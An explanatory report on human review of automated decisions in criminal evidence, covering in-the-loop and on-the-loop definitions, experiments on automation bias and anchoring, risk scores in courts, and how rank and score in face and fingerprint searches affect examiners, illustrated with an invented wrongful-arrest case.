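# Human review of automated decisions in legal evidence: when the machine answers first or acts first

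## What are the two concerns about keeping a human in the loop?

Human review of automated decisions means having a person check what a computer system has found or decided. In criminal investigations, such systems search fingerprint and face databases, look for known illegal files and draft police reports, and their output can become evidence against someone. The reviewer's main job is to catch mistakes, but two things can interfere with this. The reviewer may see the machine's answer before forming a view and be swayed by it, or the automated process may take action before anyone has checked the output.

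An invented case shows where each can happen. On a Saturday a shop camera films a man stealing a drill. The local police have a rule that nobody makes an arrest on a face match until an officer has confirmed it. Monday morning goes like this:

| Time | Step | Has an officer compared the two faces? |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A detective uploads a still from the video to a face-search program. | No |
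| 9:01 | The program compares the still with two million booking photographs and returns a candidate list, the ranked set of possible matches. A man named Dunn is at the top with a score of 94. | No |
| 9:02 | The program sends Dunn's name and picture to every patrol car. | No |
| 9:14 | Two patrol officers spot Dunn's car and stop him. | No |
| 9:20 | A reviewing officer opens the result. She sees the still beside Dunn's photograph, with his name and the score above them, and presses "confirm". | Yes, with the program's answer on the screen |
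| 9:45 | The patrol officers arrest Dunn. | Yes |

Dunn is the wrong man. At 9:20 the program's answer could have influenced the officer's, since she knew whom it had picked and how high the score was. At 9:02 the program acted before any officer had looked, which led to the roadside stop. In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years.

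### In the loop and on the loop

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. *Humanwashing* (2026) traces it to an early diagram in which a circuit of sensors and actuators is extended to include a human operator, and objects that decision systems contain no such circuit. For example, information about Dunn's arrest does not return to the shop's camera.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define the terms by the person's causal role rather than by the spatial metaphor. A human is *in the loop* when the process cannot produce its result without that person's contribution. They call this involvement constitutive and compare the person to a gate. A human is *on the loop* when the process produces its result by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. They call this involvement corrective and compare the person to a switch. An older ten-step scale of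 automation places the two on neighbouring steps. At one step, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At the next, it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between those steps.

The same person can be in the loop for one action and on the loop for another. The reviewing officer is in the loop for the arrest because the department's rule requires her confirmation. She is at best on the loop for the alert to patrol cars, and only if she can withdraw it.

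In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use the term more loosely, counting anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as in the loop. That includes many people whom Baum and Laux would describe as on the loop. They say the person need not be effective, since laws regularly install people who are not. They also call their own definition misleading because it hides everyone who shaped the system earlier. In Dunn's case, that includes whoever chose the photographs and whoever decided that a score of 94 should trigger an alert.

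Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, measure how much the person can change. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, an idealised computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and carry on with the reply. Here the human is the oracle. A question counts as real only if different replies can lead to different outputs, and the power to halt the machine does not count. Three arrangements follow:

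- In *trivial monitoring* the machine asks no real question. The person can let it finish or stop it. In mathematical terms the machine computes a total function, so the input alone settles what the output will be if there is one.
- In *endpoint action* the machine asks exactly one real question, at the end, and the reply is the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction: the machine turns the whole problem into a single question for the human.
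- In *involved interaction* the machine asks more than one real question, with no advance limit on the number, and each reply can alter the calculation that comes after it. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

In their example, a route planner can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. It can also start from the driver's goal, such as "I want to visit my sibling", ask about timing and luggage, and perhaps recommend the train.

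In the face search, Baum and Laux would call an officer who can only confirm or reject Dunn a gate, while Chiodo and colleagues would call her a trivial monitor. She would perform an endpoint action if she instead picked one face from a list of twenty. A police department can therefore truthfully write "human in the loop" even when the officer's only role is to confirm or reject a single match.

### When the machine answers first

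The first concern is an argument about independence:

1. A reviewer catches a machine's error only by reaching a different answer from the machine's.
2. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to move towards it.
3. In many review arrangements the machine's answer is on the screen from the start.
4. So reviewers in those arrangements will miss some errors that a fresh look would have caught, and their agreement with the machine confirms less than it appears to.

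Two psychological effects underlie the second premise. *Anchoring* is the tendency of people's judgements to be pulled towards the first figure or answer they see, whether it came from a machine or a colleague. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than the evidence warrants. It can also occur when the machine reports nothing, for example if an officer stops looking because the program found nothing.

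The first premise is nearly a matter of logic, and the third depends on how the screen was designed. The second has to be tested by experiments, which above all need to measure how strongly the program's answer influences the officer's. If she would have confirmed whoever was at the top of the list, her confirmation gives no further reason, beyond the score of 94, to believe that Dunn is the thief. This is true even though the program may be better at recognizing faces than she is, in which case moving towards its answer would make her more accurate.

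Requiring a person's approval does not make their judgement independent. Baum and Laux treat independence of judgement as separate from a person's causal role, so someone whose approval is indispensable may still rely on the machine to form their judgement. Their test is whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by other means. The reviewing officer passes it, since anyone can compare two photographs without software. But the concern is whether she actually formed her judgement that way at 9:20, with the name and score in front of her.

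Automated steps can also influence a reviewer before the reviewer opens the file. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines how European data protection law applies to decisions that pass through several stages, some automated and some manual. In a 2022 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt wrote that perhaps the article's most significant point is that the law focuses on the final decision and does not account for how earlier automated steps have shaped the choices. In Dunn's case, the program had discarded nearly two million other faces before the officer judged his.

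### When the machine acts first

The second concern is about timing, and it would remain even if every reviewer were perfectly independent:

1. A review can prevent a harm only if it comes before the step that causes the harm.
2. Automated processes can take such steps without waiting for a person.
3. Nobody can fully undo some of those harms afterwards.
4. So where the process acts first, even a faultless review can only limit the damage or make amends for it.

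If the officer had rejected the match at 9:20, Dunn would have driven away, but only after six minutes at the roadside as a suspect. If the alert had sent an armed team to his house, the loss could have been far worse. The concern depends mostly on the third premise, so it is minor when a step is trivial and easy to reverse, such as a note in a file that nobody reads before the review.

To decide whether a review comes too late, Baum and Laux ask whether the person can intervene before the result takes effect, not how much time has passed. A supervisor who reads a day's matches in one batch, before any are sent out, still controls each one, while an auditor who reads the logs a week later can change only future decisions. People can also exercise control in advance by setting the limits within which a system may act and revising them as they see how it behaves. Somebody did decide earlier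 that alerts should go out at 94, which is a fair reply to the second concern, but that person judged a rule and never saw Dunn's picture.

Binns and Veale's first complication, in Hildebrandt's account, is that a process can include human input in general and still leave some people without it. A department might have officers check every match scoring below 94 and send the rest straight to patrol. No officer would have checked Dunn's match, even though the department's statistics would show plenty of human review.

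### How the concerns reach a court

*Probable cause* is the level of justification that US law requires for an arrest or a search warrant. The first concern affects it directly, because if a confirmation merely repeats the program's answer, the police have only one reason when they seem to have two. A federal judge in Kentucky considered a more extreme version of this problem in November 2026. Alain Vizcay Osorio is suing a detective who, he alleges, relied solely on a face match to arrest him for check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge let the suit proceed and held that the constitution forbids arrests resting on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

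At trial, the questions about an item of evidence include its *admissibility*, which is whether a court may consider it at all, and its *weight*, which is how much it should count if the court does. A judge might admit the officer's testimony that she recognised Dunn, and a jury might then give it little weight on learning what was on her screen. *Suppression* is a court's exclusion of evidence because the authorities obtained it unlawfully, and it relates more to the second concern. If a judge finds that the 9:14 stop was unlawful, the prosecution may be unable to use whatever the patrol officers found in the car, however reliable it is.

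### Why adding a person creates a new system

Legislators and managers often add a human reviewer because machines are fast and consistent and people are good with context, so they expect the pair to have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap, after the lists engineers once made of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Even if the lists are accurate, combining the two creates problems of its own. Reviewers rubber-stamp the machine's output, and their skills fade because they practise less. They may also follow its advice for some groups of people and overrule it for others.

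Sometimes a human correction triggers the failure. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* switched the ship's error-prone navigation system to manual mode. As Crootof and colleagues recount, he did not know that this removed safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer steering between stations without realising it. The ship then collided with another vessel, killing ten sailors, and no one could have predicted this from separate lists of the captain's and the computer's strengths.

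People can still improve a poor system. Michigan ran a program that accused benefit claimants of fraud, and a later audit found that 93 percent of the accusations it made without human review were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those involving a human reviewer. The gap only roughly measures the effect of review, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even with human review, an error rate of 44 percent is very bad.

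Crootof and colleagues' advice is to settle first what the person is for. They name nine roles, which one person may combine:

| Role | What the person is there to do | In the face-search case |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for circumstances, offset bias | Notice that the thief has a scar and Dunn has none |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Return to ordinary inquiries when the program breaks down |
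| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Tell a judge which features match |
| Dignitary | Treat the subject as a person | Make sure a human being has considered Dunn |
| Accountability | Carry the responsibility | Sign the confirmation and answer for it |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | Let the department say that officers check matches |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Hold alerts to the pace at which an officer can read |
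| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | Preserve the examiner's post |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Explain the score to the detective |

The roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies the result must understand the machine's reasoning but doesn't need the power to change anything. Someone who takes the blame only needs to be present. Both concerns weaken the corrective role but can leave other roles intact, so a reviewer may satisfy a department's lawyers without catching any errors.

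### Why the concerns pull against each other

Making an automated process wait for a person prevents it from acting first, but also slows it down. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) says that with software agents, continuous human intervention would cancel the gains of automation, while too little would let unsafe actions through. It proposes calling on people only when preset conditions arise. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists scale and efficiency as the benefits of keeping people on the loop.

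Suppose the face-search program returns 300 matches a day. Careful review at fifteen minutes each takes 75 hours, a day's work for about ten officers, while review at thirty seconds each takes one officer two and a half hours. But in thirty seconds an officer can only glance at two pictures and a score, which is the kind of check the first concern is about. Having the officer study the still and write down its features before she sees any candidate addresses that concern, but it makes each review longer. The alerts then wait longer too, which strengthens the case for sending them out unreviewed.

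Delaying the review until after the action does not restore the officer's independence, because by 9:20 she has the name and the score and may also know that colleagues are holding a man at the roadside.

In extreme cases, the reviewer has almost no time to act. Chiodo and colleagues analyse the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The human operator had sat through 19 minutes of self-driving with nothing to do. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, predicted a collision at 1.5 seconds and first warned the operator at 0.2 seconds, which is roughly the limit of human reaction time. They classify automation bias as a failure of the human, and late notification and short reaction time as failures of the workflow. They find all three in this crash.

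Police work is seldom that fast, and delay can be useful, as the friction role implies. How much the two concerns conflict depends on how much harm waiting would do in each case. With an armed man in a crowd, people could die during a twenty-minute delay. The alert about the drill could have waited until the afternoon, since the drill had been missing since Saturday.

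## How far does seeing a machine's answer change a person's judgement?

Experiments mostly support the claim that seeing a machine's answer shifts people's judgement towards it, but the size of the effect varies widely. In one experiment, a wrong machine answer nearly halved the share of people who judged a case correctly. In others, people gave up a correct view for the machine's wrong one less than a tenth of the time. Several studies found that judges and public officials routinely overruled computer scores.

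### Judging guilt with a faulty AI

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge fictional defendants with help from what they believed was an AI system. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read about a homicide, a case of threats and a trespass. Each case had seven witness statements that all supported the same verdict, though two were somewhat ambiguous. The "AI" then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third, and nobody told the participants how often it erred.

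The researchers randomly split people into two groups. One group saw the AI's rating straight after the statements and confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgement with the rating no longer on the screen. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. Everyone rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, and the researchers counted "medium" as wrong.

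| Share of people who were correct | Group that judged first | Group that saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement when the AI was wrong (one case) | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgement when the AI was right (both of two cases) | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Confirming or changing the rating when the AI was wrong | 43.2% | 34.2% |

In the result people usually quote (top row), seeing a wrong rating beforehand cut the share of correct judgements from about two thirds to just over a third.

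Unaided people look surprisingly bad at easy cases in the middle row, partly because a person had to get both cases right to count. Someone who gets each case right two times in three will get both right only 44 percent of the time. If people's answers to the two cases were independent, a correct rating raised accuracy on a single case from roughly 59 to 79 percent. On the same assumption, average accuracy over all three cases was about 62 percent for those who judged first and 65 percent for those who saw the rating first. The gains on the two cases the machine rated correctly offset the loss on the third, which it got wrong, but the third is the one that matters if the person is there to catch errors.

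The bottom row gets less attention but is more troubling, because people who judged first lost their advantage once they saw the AI's wrong rating. Of the 74 people in that group, 49 were right on their own, but only 32 were right a moment later, when they had to confirm or change the AI's rating. In the other group, 26 of 76 were right at that step, and the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

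Only 25 of the 150 people (16.7 percent) adopted the wrong rating. Since 58 gave the right answer at that step, the remaining 67 must have settled on "medium". The machine's error made far more people doubtful than it persuaded to accept the wrong rating. In Dunn's case, this would be an officer who moves from "that isn't him" to "it could be him" and may not stop the match, even though she hasn't endorsed it.

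Whether "medium" should count as a mistake is debatable. If a person is right two times in three, and an equally reliable adviser whose errors are unrelated to hers disagrees with her, her chance of being right falls to one in two, and "medium" is a fair summary of what she knows. The participants could not make this calculation because they did not know the AI's error rate, but some of their shift to "medium" may have been reasonable caution.

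The second experiment was larger and gave clearer evidence. Agudo and colleagues gave 260 Spanish speakers from several countries nine cases each, dropped the ambiguous statements, and asked people to rate the probability of guilt from 0 (low) to 100 (high). The AI was wrong in three of the nine cases. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who had already seen the AI's rating suggesting guilt gave an average of 28.2, against 18.1 among those who had not. When the statements pointed to guilt, people who had already seen the AI's rating suggesting innocence gave an average of 70.8, against 79.8 among those who had not. Seeing the wrong rating first moved people's judgements by about ten points but left most people on the correct side of the scale.

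The benefit of correct ratings mostly disappeared. People who had seen a correct rating judged slightly more accurately, by 2 points for innocent defendants and 3.5 for guilty ones, but neither difference was statistically significant on its own.

In the second experiment, judging before seeing the AI's rating again gave no lasting protection. When people then confirmed or changed that rating, 31.3 percent of those who had judged first correctly rated all three cases the AI had got wrong, compared with 29.5 percent of the others. Outright compliance was again low, with 21.1 percent of those who judged first and 24.2 percent of the others adopting at least one wrong rating. The experiment cannot show how much accuracy the first group lost between their initial and later judgements, because they gave the initial one on the 100-point scale and the later one by choosing among three options.

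### Influence without any change in accuracy

Researchers have tested anchoring more directly with COMPAS, a commercial program that many US state courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They paid 225 online workers to read profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predict which would commit another crime within two years. Accuracy was 54.2 percent among the third of workers who saw only the profiles, 51.0 percent among the third who also saw the COMPAS scores, and 53.5 percent among the rest, who saw the profiles, the scores and a written warning about possible racial bias. These differences could easily be chance. COMPAS alone was right 65 percent of the time.

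In a second experiment, the scores did influence people's ratings, although the earlier result alone suggests that people ignored them. The researchers lowered each defendant's score by three points for one group and raised it by three for the other, within the limits of a ten-point scale. Both groups saw the same defendants, but the first rated their risk at 3.88 on average and the second at 5.96. The displayed scores differed by up to six points between the groups, while people's own ratings differed by about two.

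An unchanged accuracy rate is therefore weak evidence that people judged independently, because they can shift their answers substantially towards a machine's and still make as many errors as before, though different ones.

Anchoring does not require any trust in the source. In a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, judges rolled a pair of loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave eight months on average, compared with five for those who rolled a low number. The dice carried no information about the case, so the whole three-month difference was error. A risk score does carry some information, so a person who moves towards it may be right to do so, which makes experiments with real scores harder to interpret.

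### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Early research on automation bias came largely from aviation. In a 1992 simulation by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of those using a traditional checklist made that mistake. Mosier's group later attributed such errors to a mental shortcut, in which people follow the machine's cue instead of looking at the evidence. Other researchers blamed excessive trust.

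Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that the two explanations describe different failures:

- **Weak automation bias** is following a machine's output, or its silence, without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it.
- **Strong automation bias** is following the machine despite having attended to that evidence.

If the officer reviewing Dunn's match presses "confirm" without properly comparing the faces, her automation bias is weak. If she notices that the thief has a scar and Dunn has none, but confirms anyway because the score is 94, it is strong. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the weak kind as a form of negligence and the strong kind as misplaced deference. Both kinds require contrary evidence that the person could realistically have used. On this account, if an analyst has a few seconds per case and no chance to check anything,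 any resulting mistakes are due to an unreasonable workload rather than automation bias.

In a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice increased errors of failing to act by 33.3 percent and errors of acting wrongly by 65.8 percent, compared with no advice. This was partly because students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the bad advice.

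In a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, both with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they dropped their own assessment in favour of the AI's. The change improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7 percent of all assisted estimates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also on pathology, explains that counting only cases where a machine's error overturned a correct judgement separates automation bias from ordinary human mistakes.

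*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar test on participants from the US military academy at West Point and from the general public. They made an identification, received advice that contradicted it and could then switch. They switched to follow incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0 percent in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other. The design could detect only errors of following bad advice, not cases in which people overlook something because the machine doesn't flag it.

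#### Is strong automation bias really a bias?

The pathologists may have deferred to the AI because they were unsure of their own estimates and had found it reliable. That would have been rational, even if it sometimes led to errors. Rosbach and colleagues did not control for confidence, so their experiment cannot rule this out.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply that a person trusts a system too much when that trust exceeds what the system's performance warrants, regardless of how confident the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with irregular earnings to be creditworthy. A scoring program rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the program's training data contained too few people with that kind of income, but he follows the rating anyway because the program has usually been right. His self-doubt doesn't excuse him, because he had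 a specific reason to distrust the program in this case.

The reply works for the loan officer but less well for any single one of the 38 overturned estimates, since even a sound policy of deferring to a better system will produce some bad outcomes. The totals are better evidence than any single case. Switching improved 29 estimates and worsened 38, so the experts would have made fewer errors in those cases if they had never switched.

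Evidence also suggests that the label "AI" can sway people by itself. In a 2024 trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, 6 percent of participants who had already judged another player very unlikely to cooperate still cooperated with that player when they received no advice. When they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI, 44 percent did. Advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect.

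The distinction also clarifies the guilt experiments. Every participant received the witness statements before the AI's rating appeared, so failure to consult the evidence probably does not explain most of the harm. The people who judged correctly and then abandoned their answer come closer to strong automation bias. But most of them seem to have moved only halfway, to "medium", and the definition has no term for a partial change.

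### When the reviewer knows no more than the machine

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people improve a machine's answers when they are free to change them. Their 292 participants, mostly students at a Swiss technical university, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants had a short profile of each high-school student and could choose a recommendation from a statistical model or another person. The researchers made the two kinds of recommendation almost identical and told participants that both were equally accurate on average.

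Participants who had to submit the recommendation unchanged chose the model 66 percent of the time. Those who could adjust it first chose the model 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions. But their predictions were slightly worse, missing the true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 when participants could not adjust the recommendation.

People changed the recommendation 63 percent of the time, even though it was already filled in and accepting it took no effort, so rubber-stamping was not the cause. But they adjusted the recommendations with the largest errors less often than the others (60 percent compared with 64 percent), and when they did adjust a badly wrong recommendation, they moved it less. When they intervened, they also made smaller changes to the model's recommendations than to those from a person.

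Sele and Chugunova rightly conclude that the human monitors failed as an emergency brake, but the monitors had little information for catching large errors. They had only the nine facts about each student that the model used. A large error usually meant that a student had done much better or worse than those facts suggested, which nobody could have known from the facts themselves. By the definition that Jovchevski and colleagues use, much of this failure was not automation bias, because the monitors had no contrary evidence to overlook or set aside. The experiment is better evidence that permission to change a machine's answer does little good if the reviewer has no independent information.

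### Judges and officials who overrule the score

Outside the laboratory, people often resist computer scores. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on programs that predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss a court date. They conclude that the programs have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They say this should ease a common fear among lawyers that such tools cause automation bias.

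Their main evidence is the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges received the score from a widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in only some of the cases. They followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time when they had it, but they misjudged who would reoffend at rates that did not differ significantly with or without it. The COMPAS experiments show, however, that a tool can influence people considerably without changing their error rates. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the tool did not greatly change the quality of decisions, but weaker evidence that judges reached them independently.

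A more direct test of influence comes from Virginia, where courts began using a risk score in the early 2000s when sentencing nonviolent offenders. A score below a cutoff produced a recommendation against jail or prison, which the judge could ignore. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were almost equally risky. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The tiny difference in score cannot explain these gaps, so the recommendation must have influenced the judges.

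Yet the same judges followed only 44 percent of the recommendations for leniency. One Virginia judge, whom the 2019 paper quotes from earlier interviews, said of the risk scores, "I also don't go to psychics." The judges were consistently lenient toward defendants under 23, whom the formula rated as high-risk partly because of their age. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of the study, suggest that judges were pursuing aims other than predicting crime. The scores' influence appeared to decline over the years.

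This evidence has changed the older view that people would inevitably defer more to automation as they got used to it, but it applies only partly to forensic evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed mostly American studies, did not search systematically and left out research on tools that evaluate evidence. A judge who disagrees with a risk score is often weighing mercy or the seriousness of the crime against a forecast, whereas an officer confirming a face match only has to decide whether the faces match, and has no competing aim that would give her a reason to depart from the program's answer.

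#### Call workers and the faulty scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied officials whose task is closer to checking a machine's output. Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. After the county introduced the score in 2016, a technical fault fed wrong inputs into the program, and some cases showed a score that was too high or too low.

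The workers relied on more than the faulty scores. Among cases displayed with a mid-range score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher for investigation, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. The later investigations supported their decisions, as social workers accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

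The workers were less successful at catching false alarms. The program flagged the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. Workers investigated 66 percent of all flagged cases and 57 percent of those flagged only because of the fault. In most of the lower score ranges, they showed no clear sign of noticing that a score was too high. This matters for criminal investigations, where reviewers are usually there to catch false alarms.

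De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions, so they could not vary the conditions. They think three things helped: the workers could hear the call and look up the underlying records, where the correct information still appeared; they had learned the job before the score existed; and they had the authority to disagree. Workers who start after a score is introduced may not do as well.

### What could explain the differences

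The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The studies suggest more specific explanations, but none accounts for everything.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their own work. Many of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. The studies that did find bias in experts doing realistic tasks had much weaker evidence for it. These differences in expertise and realism would explain why call workers did better than the people in the guilt experiments.

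But expertise does not prevent this effect. The pathologists were experts doing a familiar task. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when given wrong recommendations. A 1998 study by Mosier's group even found that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had failed to report.

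The effect of a machine's answer may depend on whether the person is making a diagnosis or a prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a truth that a person could in principle find. Studies of prediction have found more evidence of the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a program's advice after seeing it make mistakes. Because people know that forecasts fail, a judge may find a risk score easy to dismiss. Fingerprint and face comparisons are questions of diagnosis and have experiments of their own. The pattern is far from settled, because the 2025 survey found that most of the studies reporting automation bias involved prediction, and it suggests that the difficulty of predicting made the bias worse.

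Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people changed only 7 percent of their predictions after seeing a program's. Those people had already committed to an answer, and they knew the program was right only 68 percent of the time. Agudo and colleagues think both facts may have limited the program's influence. But in their own results, many people judged correctly first and then retreated from that judgement, so it is doubtful that judging first explains the limited influence by itself. Whether judging first works as a remedy depends on what the reviewer does after seeing the machine's answer.

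Incentives can lead a person to follow a machine's advice without believing it. In 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges could already see the risk levels, so the main change was the advice. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendations alone increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Leniency rose by about 15 percentage points even for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, although any judge could already see that they were low-risk.

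Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone against a recommendation takes the blame if that person commits a crime, but a judge who followed the recommendation shares the blame with its designers. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk tools because doing so reduced their own professional risk, even though many of them did not consider the tools especially reliable. They do not count this as automation bias, since it does not come from trust in the machine. The result can still be the same for the person whose case is being decided. An officer who privately doubts the match to Dunn may still confirm it if nobody would blame her for agreeing with the program.

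Laboratory experiments could understate deference as well as exaggerate it. The guilt experiments were modelled on RisCanvi, a program that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia. Officials there disagree with its rating only 3.2 percent of the time, although just 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues contrast the officials' high rate of agreement with the low compliance in their experiments. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the agreement rate covers correct ratings as well as wrong ones, and officials might have reached most of the same ratings by themselves. To find out, someone would have to record the officials' own ratings before they saw the program's.

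## How do automated search results affect fingerprint and face examiners?

In experiments on fingerprint and face searches, a candidate's rank and score affected how long people spent on a comparison and how alike the two images seemed. The evidence that rank and score change the final decision is weaker. When people only have to compare two faces, help from an accurate program usually makes them more accurate, but they still make more mistakes than the program would alone.

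### How a search works

A face search goes through five steps:

1. The program finds the face in the image, such as the still of the man stealing the drill.
2. It converts the face into a *vector*, a list of typically 128 to 512 numbers. Photographs of the same person usually produce similar vectors.
3. It compares this vector with the stored vector of every face in the database and calculates a similarity score for each.
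4. It ranks the faces by score and returns the highest as a candidate list.
5. A person compares the candidates with the original image and decides whether any of them is the same person.

The system that Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, worked with scores two faces by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

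similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths. If each face had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give 24 / 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would give 0. This system treats two faces as the same person if they score 0.40 or more. A higher threshold would produce fewer false matches but miss more true ones.

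Other programs convert their scores to a scale of 0 to 100. Dunn's 94 would measure how alike two photographs are, not the chance that he is the thief. A search set to return the twenty best candidates will return twenty faces even when the thief is not in the database.

In a fingerprint search, an examiner enters a *latent mark*, a print left at a scene, into an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS). The system compares the mark's features with those of stored prints and returns candidates. The examiner then judges each candidate to be an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive.

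### Why larger databases make the comparison harder

Suppose one man in 200,000 looks enough like the thief to fool a careful officer. A database of 3,000 men has about a 1.5 percent chance of including a lookalike. A database of two million will include about ten, and the search program will put them near the top of the list because it ranks faces by similarity. The larger database is also more likely to include the thief, but if he isn't there, the officer sees only the best lookalikes.

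In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, point out that the two prints were remarkably similar and that the FBI found Mayfield's only because its system could search tens of millions of prints. They argue that examiners may need to require more similarity when a print comes from such a search than when police found the suspect by other means. At the time, they found no guidance on this from the profession's main bodies or from dozens of laboratories.

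Face searches are difficult even for professionals. Carragher and Hancock describe a 2015 experiment by White, Dunn and colleagues, in which a commercial system searched a database of millions of images and returned eight candidates for each face. Participants picked the right person 45 percent of the time when that person was among the eight, and correctly rejected all eight only 45 percent of the time when the person was absent. Passport reviewers who used the software every day also made errors in more than half of the trials. In a 2018 study by Heyer and colleagues, both novices and professionals made more errors as the candidate lists grew longer.

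### Moving the matching fingerprint

In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether a print's position on a candidate list affects experts. They gave 23 working fingerprint examiners lists of 10 or 20 candidates for each of 160 marks, for a total of 55,200 comparisons. The examiners thought this was ordinary casework and had to judge every candidate, even after finding a match. About half the lists contained the true match, which the researchers had placed at the top, just below the top, lower down or last.

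In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), Stewart and Kukucka write that Dror and Wertheim's 2011 report showed examiners spent more time on the top print and identified it more often, whether or not it matched. The numbers in the 2011 report support the claim about time, but only part of the claim about identifications.

Examiners spent significantly longer on a matching print at the top of the list than on the same print lower down, but they were no better overall at recognising it there. They missed 26.2 percent of matches at the top, 28.3 and 31.3 percent in the two middle positions, and 26.3 percent at the bottom. These differences could easily be due to chance.

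When examiners compared prints quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower on the list of search results than one at the top, and the gap shrank as they took longer. Dror and Wertheim caution that they found only a correlation between speed and error. Examiners may have missed matches because they hurried, or they may have moved on quickly because the prints already looked different to them.

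False identifications, in which an examiner matches a mark to the wrong person's print, were rare. Examiners made 49 in the 55,200 comparisons, mostly in the first and second positions on the lists. In 37 of them, the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list, which can't be correct and may just mean that someone clicked the wrong button. The other 12 were still concentrated near the top.

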